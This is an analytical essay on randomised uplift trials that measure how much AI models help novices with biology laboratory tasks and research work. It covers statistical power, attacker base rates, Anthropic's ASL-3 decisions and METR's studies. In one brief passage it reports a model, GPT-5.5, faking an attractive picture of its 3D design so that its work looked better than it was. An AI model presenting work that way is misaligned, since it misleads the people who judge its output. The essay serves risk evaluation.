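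The results for growing cells fit the argument less well. Experts had expected this task to be hard for beginners because it requires careful handling and the ability to judge by sight whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task on which AI seemed to help most. AI gave no apparent help with the DNA task, which relied more on computer work. We would expect roughly the opposite if models had mastered the planning and lacked only a way to teach manual skill.

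Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They consider the need for basic skills a weak defence because many students and amateurs acquire them.

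Most of those students had teachers, though, and the participants in the trial did not, so the number of biology graduates is poor evidence of what people can learn alone. The trial is better evidence. Success rates in its internet group ranged from 7% to 78%, which suggests that how much people can learn alone depends on the task.

Better models don't always produce reliable plans either. The benchmark *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can plan a complete piece of DNA work. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. Its failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment needed could see the mistakes. On one set of 50 tasks, the model succeeded in 27% of single attempts but solved 36 tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. A beginner would often have to try the ten plans in the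 laboratory to find out which was right.

So it is reasonable to expect newer models to do better on the DNA task in the Active Site trial, but much less certain that they would do well on a different task of similar difficulty. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little improvement. After learning the trial's result, they typically predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The recount, which came after these predictions, gives some reason to raise them.

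### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial had a result more favourable to AI, but it is very weak evidence of an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers asked each participant to complete a harmless three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

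On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A later test confirmed the correct product for only three people with AI and two without.

If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap in AI's favour at least as large as the first one about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's effect.

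Romero-Severson and colleagues think that people and laboratories vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies, so they don't regard the lack of statistical significance as the main problem. They think researchers should instead record in detail what participants do, where they go wrong and how they use the AI. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, which a pass rate would not have revealed.

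The Active Site trial partly supports Romero-Severson and colleagues, who recommend giving up on statistical power. Its main comparison was inconclusive, and the notebooks and conversations were at least as informative. But detailed records of AI users can't show how the same people would have done with a search engine. For that, researchers need a control group with enough people in it to tell a real difference from luck. Giving up on statistical power would therefore leave the question of uplift unanswered.

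### Why benchmark scores don't carry over

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a benchmark may compare a model with an expert, whereas these trials compare beginners with and without the model. A model could outscore any virologist on a benchmark and still be of little help to a beginner who can learn the same thing from a video.

This can happen even in computer tasks. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper in advance. Novices with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%, which is no real difference. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others. Still, it fits the idea that AI helps less when people already have the right source.

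Benchmarks also supply a good question, which a beginner has to find alone. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, or even that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark for this reason. It says that tests based on images and charts chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory evidence.

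Another difference is that a project requires many correct decisions, while a benchmark scores each one separately. Suppose a model gives the right advice 80% of the time, and a project needs ten correct decisions. If the errors are independent, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of projects will get all ten right at the first attempt. Retrying helps only if the person can work out which decision was wrong. This is probably one reason the models did well on short questions while so many of their users went into the laboratory with an unworkable plan.

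Users also fail to get a model's best answers, a problem known as weak elicitation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored 49% on one molecular biology test, while novices using AI scored 25%. The test required no laboratory skill, so the gap must have come from how the novices asked for help or what they did with the answers. The gap was smaller on other tests, and on one the novices with AI did better than any model alone.

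In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose what went wrong. However, people who uploaded more images or used AI more heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That doesn't rule out weak elicitation, since people who are struggling may ask for more help, and people who use AI more don't necessarily use it better.

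Weak elicitation and model errors are hard to separate, because the models made more errors when they got poor prompts. The same wrong answer can count as the user's failure or the model's, since either a better prompt or a better model would have prevented it. The distinction matters less for predicting the effect of newer models, because a model that handles poor prompts well would reduce both problems.

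Model errors have the most direct laboratory support of these explanations, though mainly for one task. Weak elicitation has good support from the computer tests. Physical skill clearly mattered in some tasks, but less than many people had assumed. Nobody has varied these causes separately in a single experiment, so their shares of the gap are unknown. If model errors and weak elicitation account for much of the gap, uplift could rise quickly with better models, even if beginners' physical skills don't improve.

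## Can a trial on volunteers tell us about rare, determined attackers?

A company deciding whether to buy a coding assistant needs to know the average effect across its staff, since it doesn't matter which programmers produce the extra work. Misuse is different, because almost nobody would use AI to commit mass murder. The risk depends on how much AI helps the few who would, and they don't volunteer for trials. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, their account of the 16 interviews described earlier, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than averages.

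Even an accurate average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose AI enables one person in 1,000 to succeed where they would otherwise fail, and does nothing for anyone else. A trial that gives AI to 77 people would have a 93% chance of including no one who benefits.

### Three factors in the harm

A simple formula separates what a trial can measure from what it can't:

expected harm = number who try × chance that each succeeds × damage from a success

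A trial provides evidence only about the chance of success. Researchers choose how many people to recruit, so the trial can't show how many attackers would try. They also choose a harmless task, so there is no damage to measure.

Nobody can tell whether a risk ratio is trivial or grave without the other two factors. In each row of this invented table, AI doubles the chance of success.

| Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year without AI | With AI |
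|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 2 |

The same ratio of 2 adds 1,000 expected deaths a year in the middle row and one in the bottom row.

AI can also change the other factors. If people came to believe AI had made such an attack easy, and three tried each year instead of one, expected deaths in the middle row would rise to 6,000. The damage depends partly on defenders, who may have AI too. The formula uses averages, so it understates the harm if the most capable attackers also intend the most damage.

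A laboratory trial tests only some of the steps an attacker would have to complete. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they tested the steps separately instead of as one continuous project. Small gains at each stage could compound. The researchers' hierarchical model estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42. If an attack had four independent stages and AI had that effect on each, the chance of completing all four would be about four times as high. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, though the 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35.

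### What a null result excludes

A null result rules out only effects that the trial would probably have detected. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, and a trial has 77 people in each group. The usual statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to almost 20%. If AI doubled the rate to 10%, the trial would miss the effect almost four times in five.

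The rarer success is, the more people researchers need to detect a doubling.

| Success rate without AI | With AI | People needed in each group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Hong and colleagues expected much higher success rates than they found. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people in each group. They calculated that, at the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

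Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 13% for that group's success rate. Even the top of that range is far below the forecasters' typical prediction of 27%. For estimating harm, the success rate is at least as useful as the ratio between the groups, because the formula uses the chance of success itself. But this rate applies only to people like the volunteers working under the same conditions. A 13% chance of success would also be alarming if it applied to real attackers. Even if nobody in the AI group had succeeded, the true rate could have been almost 4%.

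### Routes nobody tested

Attackers can choose their method, but trial designers have to pick one to test. Suppose one method succeeds 2% of the time and another 1%, and AI doesn't help with the first but raises the second's success rate to 8%. An attacker who picks the better method now has an 8% chance of success instead of 2%, but a trial of the first method would find no effect.

A trial can also cause too much alarm. If AI raised the chance of success by the harder route from 0.5% to 1.5%, a trial of that route would correctly show a tripling, but attackers who already had a 2% chance by the easier route would be no better off.

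A null result on one route is still weak evidence about others. A member of the trial's team, writing for METR, thinks the trial holds lessons for many threat models because models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. This inference is reasonable if the same weaknesses limit a model on every route. But AI seemed to help with growing cells and not with assembling DNA, so its effect may differ even between steps in the same laboratory.

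### Volunteers in place of attackers

The table lists the main ways the volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial differed from a determined attacker, and whether each difference probably made their chance of success lower or higher than an attacker's.

| In the trial | Compared with an attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Hourly pay and a bonus for staying to the end | too low |
| Eight weeks, with no study allowed outside the sessions | too low |
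| Working alone, with email and messaging blocked | too low |
| A safe, fully equipped laboratory | too high |
| Materials on request, with no need to avoid suspicion | too high |
| AI models without safety classifiers | too high |

A trial can underestimate attackers' chance of success and still measure the uplift correctly. Suppose strong motivation raises the success rate from 6% to 12% without AI and from 7% to 13% with AI. The volunteers' success rates are then much too low as estimates for attackers, but the measured uplift of one percentage point is correct. An accomplice with training in biology would raise an attacker's chance of success but might reduce the uplift, since the attacker could ask the accomplice instead of the AI.

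The missing safety classifiers affect the uplift more directly, because an attacker using a company's public model would have to get past its classifiers. The attacker could instead download a model and remove its safeguards, but the best downloadable models are usually some months behind.

Nobody has measured these errors, so we can't assume they cancel out. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The same difficulty arises in hacking trials, where researchers build the systems that participants attack. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that the uplift measured in such a trial doesn't matter if those systems aren't realistic.

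### Novices or experts

Some critics think that trials with novices study the wrong people. Several of the best-known attackers were not novices. Members with graduate degrees worked on the weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Critics also argue that experts will benefit from a better model before novices do, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed will learn of the risk from experts too late.

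The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

Whether experts or novices pose the larger risk depends on how likely a novice is to succeed. Suppose there are, on average, 0.2 expert attackers, each with a one in ten chance of success, and 300 novice attackers, each with a one in 10,000 chance. The expected number of successes is then 0.02 for experts and 0.03 for novices. If a novice's chance is instead one in 100,000, the figure for novices falls to 0.003, and experts are by far the larger risk. No trial has measured chances this small. The calculation also assumes that expertise is fixed and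 unrelated to intent, although a determined person might study for years or recruit others. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons still failed.

The claim that experts gain first is plausible but uncertain. In the workplace trials, AI helped consultants working outside their field more than it helped programmers on projects they knew well. By analogy, the people to watch may be those with some biology training who are stuck on a particular step. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience in biology changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but they admitted only people with very little laboratory experience.

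METR's author recommends starting on trials with experts now, because these trials will be much harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for research that nobody has done before, and work with dangerous applications needs closer supervision.

Evidence from actual misuse can supply some of what trials lack. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The person asking was presumably a working scientist. Attackers are hard to count in cases like this because such research can also lead to better vaccines and treatments.

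### Anthropic's planning trial

The clearest case of a company using an uplift trial to make a decision comes from Anthropic in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. The policy also required them if Anthropic had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold, according to the company's *Activating ASL3 protections*. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

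Anthropic describes the trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the technical document released with the models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

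| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis had concluded that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but the company considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. Other evidence also supported this decision, including tests in which specialists questioned the models at length.

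The size of the trial alone justified the caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If the ± figures are standard errors, the interval is wider.

The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was less useful because no result in this trial could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but if that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75.

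Doubling a group's score also doesn't necessarily double its chance of success. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so arguably nobody in either group had a workable plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure how uplift on such a test translates to the real world, and that text-based trials are much weaker proxies. Scores can still give an earlier warning than a count of successes, because they can rise before anyone succeeds.

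Anthropic also had some laboratory evidence. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work. It found no sign of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. With so few people and such easy tasks, the pilot could hardly have found an effect, so Anthropic was right not to treat it as reassurance.

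Few developers had run such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, although OpenAI had published its planning experiment the year before.

### What Anthropic's policy asks for now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19, and a model reaches it if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

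Neither threshold includes an uplift ratio. The company says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed either threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. It expects to meet this standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it. It does promise to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version, 3.4, as current on December 2.

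Dropping the fixed ratio has advantages, given the problems with the 2025 lines. An argument can also cover factors that a trial leaves out, such as how easily attackers can get past the safeguards. But an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a number, and according to the policy itself, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good one.

The two thresholds also require different evidence. The Active Site trial is relevant to the threshold about novices, but hardly at all to the one about expert teams. According to ABC News, the company said that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it "cannot make that same assurance" about its current models.

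### Acting before a trial shows uplift

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. The argument for doing so is that omitting necessary safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million a year, including the harm to legitimate research, and would prevent an expected loss of $2 billion a year if the model is dangerous. They are then worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1% ($20 million ÷ $2 billion).

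Critics can object that with such a low bar, no result could reassure anyone. To test this, suppose the company initially believes there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning it would double novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. The table shows how far a null result should lower that probability.

| People in each group | Chance of detecting the doubling | Probability of danger after a null result |
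|---|---|---|
| 77 | 22% | 8% |
| 435 | 80% | 2% |
| about 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% |

The objection is correct for small trials, since a null result from 77 people in each group should hardly change anyone's mind. A trial with 1,000 in each group could bring the probability below 1%, but only if its result applied to attackers. If there is a one in ten chance that the volunteers' results are no guide to attackers, the probability stays at about 1.1% even after the largest trial, and more participants would not lower it much further.

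However, the bar depends on the cost of the safeguards, which can be large. If blocked research brought that cost to $200 million a year, the bar would be 10%, and even the smallest trial's null result would fall below it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed the model's filters in August 2026 because they were stopping too much harmless work. After the change, the model blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, but it still refused work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A company can therefore reduce the cost of its safeguards by making them more precise, without first proving that the model is safe.

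The 2025 decision also shows that a trial result could reassure Anthropic in practice, because Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 helped persuade the company that it didn't need the stricter safeguards. But a ratio of 2.53 did not reassure the company, even though it was below the published threshold of 2.8. The effective threshold was somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, and outsiders could not have known where.

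*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would make this clearer. Developers would state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they had registered those conditions in advance. The standard is mainly for benchmarks, but the same rule would work for uplift trials. A company that can't name a result that would lead it to relax its safeguards should admit that its decision doesn't depend on the trial.

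METR's author separates deciding to develop safeguards from deciding to use them. Development takes months, so a company that starts only after a trial finds uplift will be too late. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

A company can wait for a trial before using its safeguards only if it can reverse the release. If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can tighten the filters after a worrying result. METR's author thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, so the evidence has to come before the release.

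## How long does a result stay valid as models and users change?

A model may stay in use for years after the trial that supported its release, while conditions around it change. A trial's date therefore limits its external validity, just as its location does. Economists studying farming, small business and schooling have measured how much results depend on when a study was run.

Most studies in development economics estimate an effect from one year's data, and their confidence intervals allow only for sampling error. Rosenzweig and Udry (2020), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, used data from several years to examine the variation these intervals omit. In Ghana and India, farmers' returns on planting-time investments depended heavily on the rain that followed. In each country, an estimate from a single year had only a 5% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the expected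 return. Changes in crop prices moved the returns by similar amounts.

The date can matter just as much in a randomised trial. Rosenzweig and Udry cite an analysis of a deworming trial in Kenya, which suggests that the trial's estimates may be up to twice as high as they would have been in a year of typical rainfall, when children would have had far fewer worms. Sometimes the year studied happens to be typical. Esther Duflo's estimate of the return to schooling in Indonesia, based on one census, was close to the average for the decade, but another census year would have given a considerably higher estimate.

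Comparing different places in the same year doesn't solve the problem. In Ghana, differences between wetter and drier villages did not match what happened to the same farmers in wetter and drier years, perhaps because villages with more rain on average were also richer. Similarly, people who pay for the newest AI model probably differ from those who use a free one, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to predict what will happen when everyone moves to the newer model.

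Results from an AI trial are hard to apply to later years because the treatment itself keeps improving, and nobody has data on the models that people will use in two years. Reweighting the results can't solve this, just as it can't show how the treatment would affect a group of people that the trial never enrolled. Trial results that depend on the weather stay useful for longer because weather varies around an average that changes slowly. With a long rainfall record, researchers can work out how unusual the year of a trial was and adjust for it.

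Averaging results from several years may not help either. Suppose an AI tool's effect was 10 points in 2024 and 15 in 2025. If the effect varies randomly from year to year, the average of 12.5 is a sensible guess for 2026. But if the effect is rising by 5 points a year, it will be 20 in 2026, and the average is a worse guess than the 2025 result alone.

### Four moving parts

At least four things can change between a trial and a decision, or even during the trial.

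| What changes | Usual change | Old estimate of uplift is probably |
|---|---|---|
| The model | becomes more capable | too low |
| The tools around it | let the model do more of the work | too low |
| Users' skill with AI | rises | too low |
| The control condition | improves as AI enters search and ordinary work | too high |

AI models can improve a lot in less time than it takes to run and publish a trial. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and data analysis. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Three recent models in the July tests scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 16.1%, so a trial's date isn't enough to tell how good its AI was. Access can also get worse for a while, for example when a company tightens a model's filters.

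Better tools can increase the uplift from a model that hasn't changed. By February 2026, the agent Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the commits on GitHub, according to METR (2026). Better tools matter most for downloadable models, which remain available after those tools appear. If people gain nothing from using such a model in a chat window, that is weak evidence about what they could do with it inside an agent. However, Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that even a change in the user interface could help or hinder people.

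Users usually get better at working with AI, which makes an early estimate of uplift too low. But uplift can also grow because people get worse at working without AI. Suppose a programmer completes 10 tasks a week alone and 12 with AI, an uplift of 20%. Two years later, out of practice, the programmer completes 9 alone and still 12 with AI. The uplift has risen to 33%, but the employer gets no more work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this kind of dependence among the effects that a short study can't detect.

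Improvements in the control condition have the opposite effect, making an old estimate too high. If a company's staff already get AI answers from their search engine, a trial against plain internet search will overstate what they would gain from a new model. This isn't a problem for decisions that call for a comparison with plain search. The control group can also gain access to AI while a trial is running, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants may use commercial tools after hours.

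If all four parts change together, uplift can stay the same while people's performance changes a lot. Suppose 25% of novices complete a task with plain search and 40% with an AI model, an uplift of 15 points. Two years later, 50% complete it with a search engine that includes AI, and 65% with the newest model. The uplift is still 15 points, but a novice with ordinary tools is now twice as likely to succeed.

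When the available models change during a trial, the effect on the results is hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection for Zhang and colleagues' study of novices. The researchers let participants use it, but only 11% did, and the study found no significant impact on the results. But even if Opus 4 had raised scores by 20 points and the older models by 10, the average gain would have been at most 0.89 × 10 + 0.11 × 20 = 11.1 points, which a study of that size could hardly have distinguished from 10.

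### The useful life of a null result

How long a null result can support a decision depends on how fast the effect might grow:

months of use = (effect that would change the decision − largest effect compatible with the trial) ÷ fastest plausible growth per month

Suppose a company would add safeguards if a model raised novices' success rate by 20 percentage points. Its trial finds no significant effect, with a confidence interval that reaches up to 8 points. If better tools and growing skill could add 1.5 points a month, the result stays valid for (20 − 8) ÷ 1.5 = 8 months. That period starts when researchers collect the data, so if they take five months to analyse and publish it, three months remain. A small trial's result stays valid for less time than a large one's because its confidence interval reaches higher.

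A single trial can't show the growth rate, because it measures the effect only once. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models, or find something easier to measure that changes along with the effect.

### Benchmarks as surrogate outcomes

A trial may need many years to show whether a drug prevents strokes, so medical researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, that responds sooner. Benchmark scores might serve as a surrogate outcome for AI, since a company can test a new model on a benchmark far more quickly than it can run a trial.

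Suppose novices gained 10 points from a model that scored 40 on a benchmark, and similar novices gained 16 points from a model that scored 60. Each extra benchmark point corresponds to 0.3 points of uplift, so the predicted uplift from a new model that scores 80 is 22 points. This calculation needs at least two trials with the same tasks and similar people, and few such pairs exist. It also assumes that the trend continues at benchmark scores higher than those of the models tested.

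The prediction is reliable only if the benchmark captures every path by which the model affects people's performance, so that two models with the same score give the same uplift. A well-known surrogate measure in medicine did not meet this condition. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more irregular beats were more likely to die. A large randomised trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. The drugs also affected survival in a way that measuring irregular beats did not capture.

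An AI model can affect a person's work in many ways, such as answering correctly, interpreting a vague question, detecting that the user has left something out, or explaining a step so that a beginner can follow it. Most benchmarks mainly measure correct answers to clear questions. A model's score could therefore rise without the model helping beginners any more, or stay the same while the model gets much better at handling vague questions.

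Benchmarks and trials have already disagreed several times. Models did well on programming benchmarks in early 2025, yet AI slowed down the programmers in METR's first trial. In a talk presented by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker attributes the discrepancy to differences in what each measurement rewards. Automatic tests, for example, can pass code that the maintainers of a mature project would send back. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that outscored virologists gave novices little measurable help, although 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that mattered in that trial.

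On 12 June 2026, an American export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and until 1 July programmers who had been using it mostly went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Although Fable 5 scored almost twice as high on the Remote Labor Index, Yining Hua of Harvard found that the downgrade barely changed how often projects merged these programmers' work, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase, while starting to use a coding agent at all made much more difference. The evidence is observational, and programmers may have put off their hardest tasks until Fable 5 came back. Reviewers may also limit how much code a project merges, whichever model wrote it.

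A proxy can also stop tracking the real outcome as models improve. The Remote Labor Index relies on people to judge whether a client would accept an AI's work, which is expensive. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate this judgment. The researchers tuned an AI judge on four earlier systems until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%, but the same judge accepted far too much work from the two newest models. Newer models can also produce work that only looks good. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D design.

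Some kinds of work are also harder to test. METR's best-known benchmark result is that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling every four months. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were weaker at those requiring judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

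In most of these cases, someone relying on benchmarks would have expected AI to help more than it did. Benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for calculating a new uplift figure, but a large rise in scores is still a good reason to stop relying on an old null result. Doing so assumes only that higher-scoring models could plausibly give more uplift, which is a much weaker assumption than a fixed rate of 0.3 points.

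Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest deriving benchmarks from large uplift trials. Researchers could, for example, give a new model the questions that participants asked, including the vague ones. This would cover more of the paths users take, though a better first answer would have led participants to ask different follow-up questions.

A company can also repeat a trial's task with the model working alone. Anthropic did this with Project Fetch, an experiment in which people without robotics experience had tried to program a robot to fetch a beach ball. Working alone, a newer Claude model got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball back towards the start, but like the earlier participants, it could not control the ball well enough to succeed. This method avoids the need to recruit people, but it measures the model's ability instead of the uplift.

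### METR's fixed-task pilot

Researchers can avoid relying on a benchmark by giving people two different models and comparing how well people do with each. In February 2026, after many programmers had refused to work without AI, METR proposed giving everyone the same task to do with or without AI. Its later pilot used a fixed task but gave everyone an AI.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training, run as fast as possible. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

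The 1.8 speed-up is in participants' time, not in how fast their scripts run. Suppose that people with Opus 4.6 cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 40 in eight hours, while people with Fable 5 cut it to 40 minutes in 4.4 hours and to 36 in eight. After eight hours, the running times would differ by only 10%, because the easiest improvements come first. The speed-up also depends on the performance level researchers choose to compare. If both groups had taken two hours to cut the running time to 60 minutes, there would be no speed-up at that level.

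This design avoids some of the problems in METR's late-2025 trial. Keen users have less reason to refuse when everyone gets an AI, and participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. The design also counts only active human time, so an hour in which an agent runs unattended doesn't count as an hour of work. But the 1.8 figure therefore leaves out waiting, so a project might not finish 1.8 times sooner.

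The pilot is early work, published as a research note with less review than METR's full research posts. It used a single task, so it can't show how much the speed-up varies between tasks. The script's running time is also easy to measure automatically, and METR has found that AI does better on work that can be measured this way than on work that requires judgment. The speed-up is probably smaller for research where people have to decide what is worth trying.

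The result may be consistent with Hua's finding that losing Fable 5 hardly mattered. Hua's programmers mostly went back to Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in METR's pilot, and their work counted only after it passed review. Fable 5 could speed up the technical work in both settings and still have little effect on how much code projects merge.

Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps. If people with Opus 4.6 are twice as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 are 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead reduces people's speed by 20%, those with Fable 5 are only 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 times as fast.

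Researchers could link a series of trials that each compare a new model with the previous one by multiplying the speed-ups, much as statisticians link yearly price changes. The errors would accumulate, so if each of four trials had an independent standard error of 15%, the product would have a standard error of about 30%. The first trial would also need a group without AI.

Comparing how fast people work with two models also requires that people with the older model can do the task. If none of them gets a working result, there is no completion time to compare against, and the speed-up is undefined. For dangerous capabilities, a model that first makes a task possible may matter more than one that speeds up a task people could already do.

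### Evidence from inside a company

Some decisions concern a whole organisation, which researchers can't split into comparable groups with and without AI. One example is Anthropic's early warning threshold for risks from AI that automates AI research. METR used internal records rather than a trial to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about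 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI's extra help would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18, so that help made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

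Internal records have advantages over a trial because they cover the newest models and every stage of the work without requiring anyone to give up AI. But they have no control condition, so METR had to compare the company with its own past and judge how much of the change was due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

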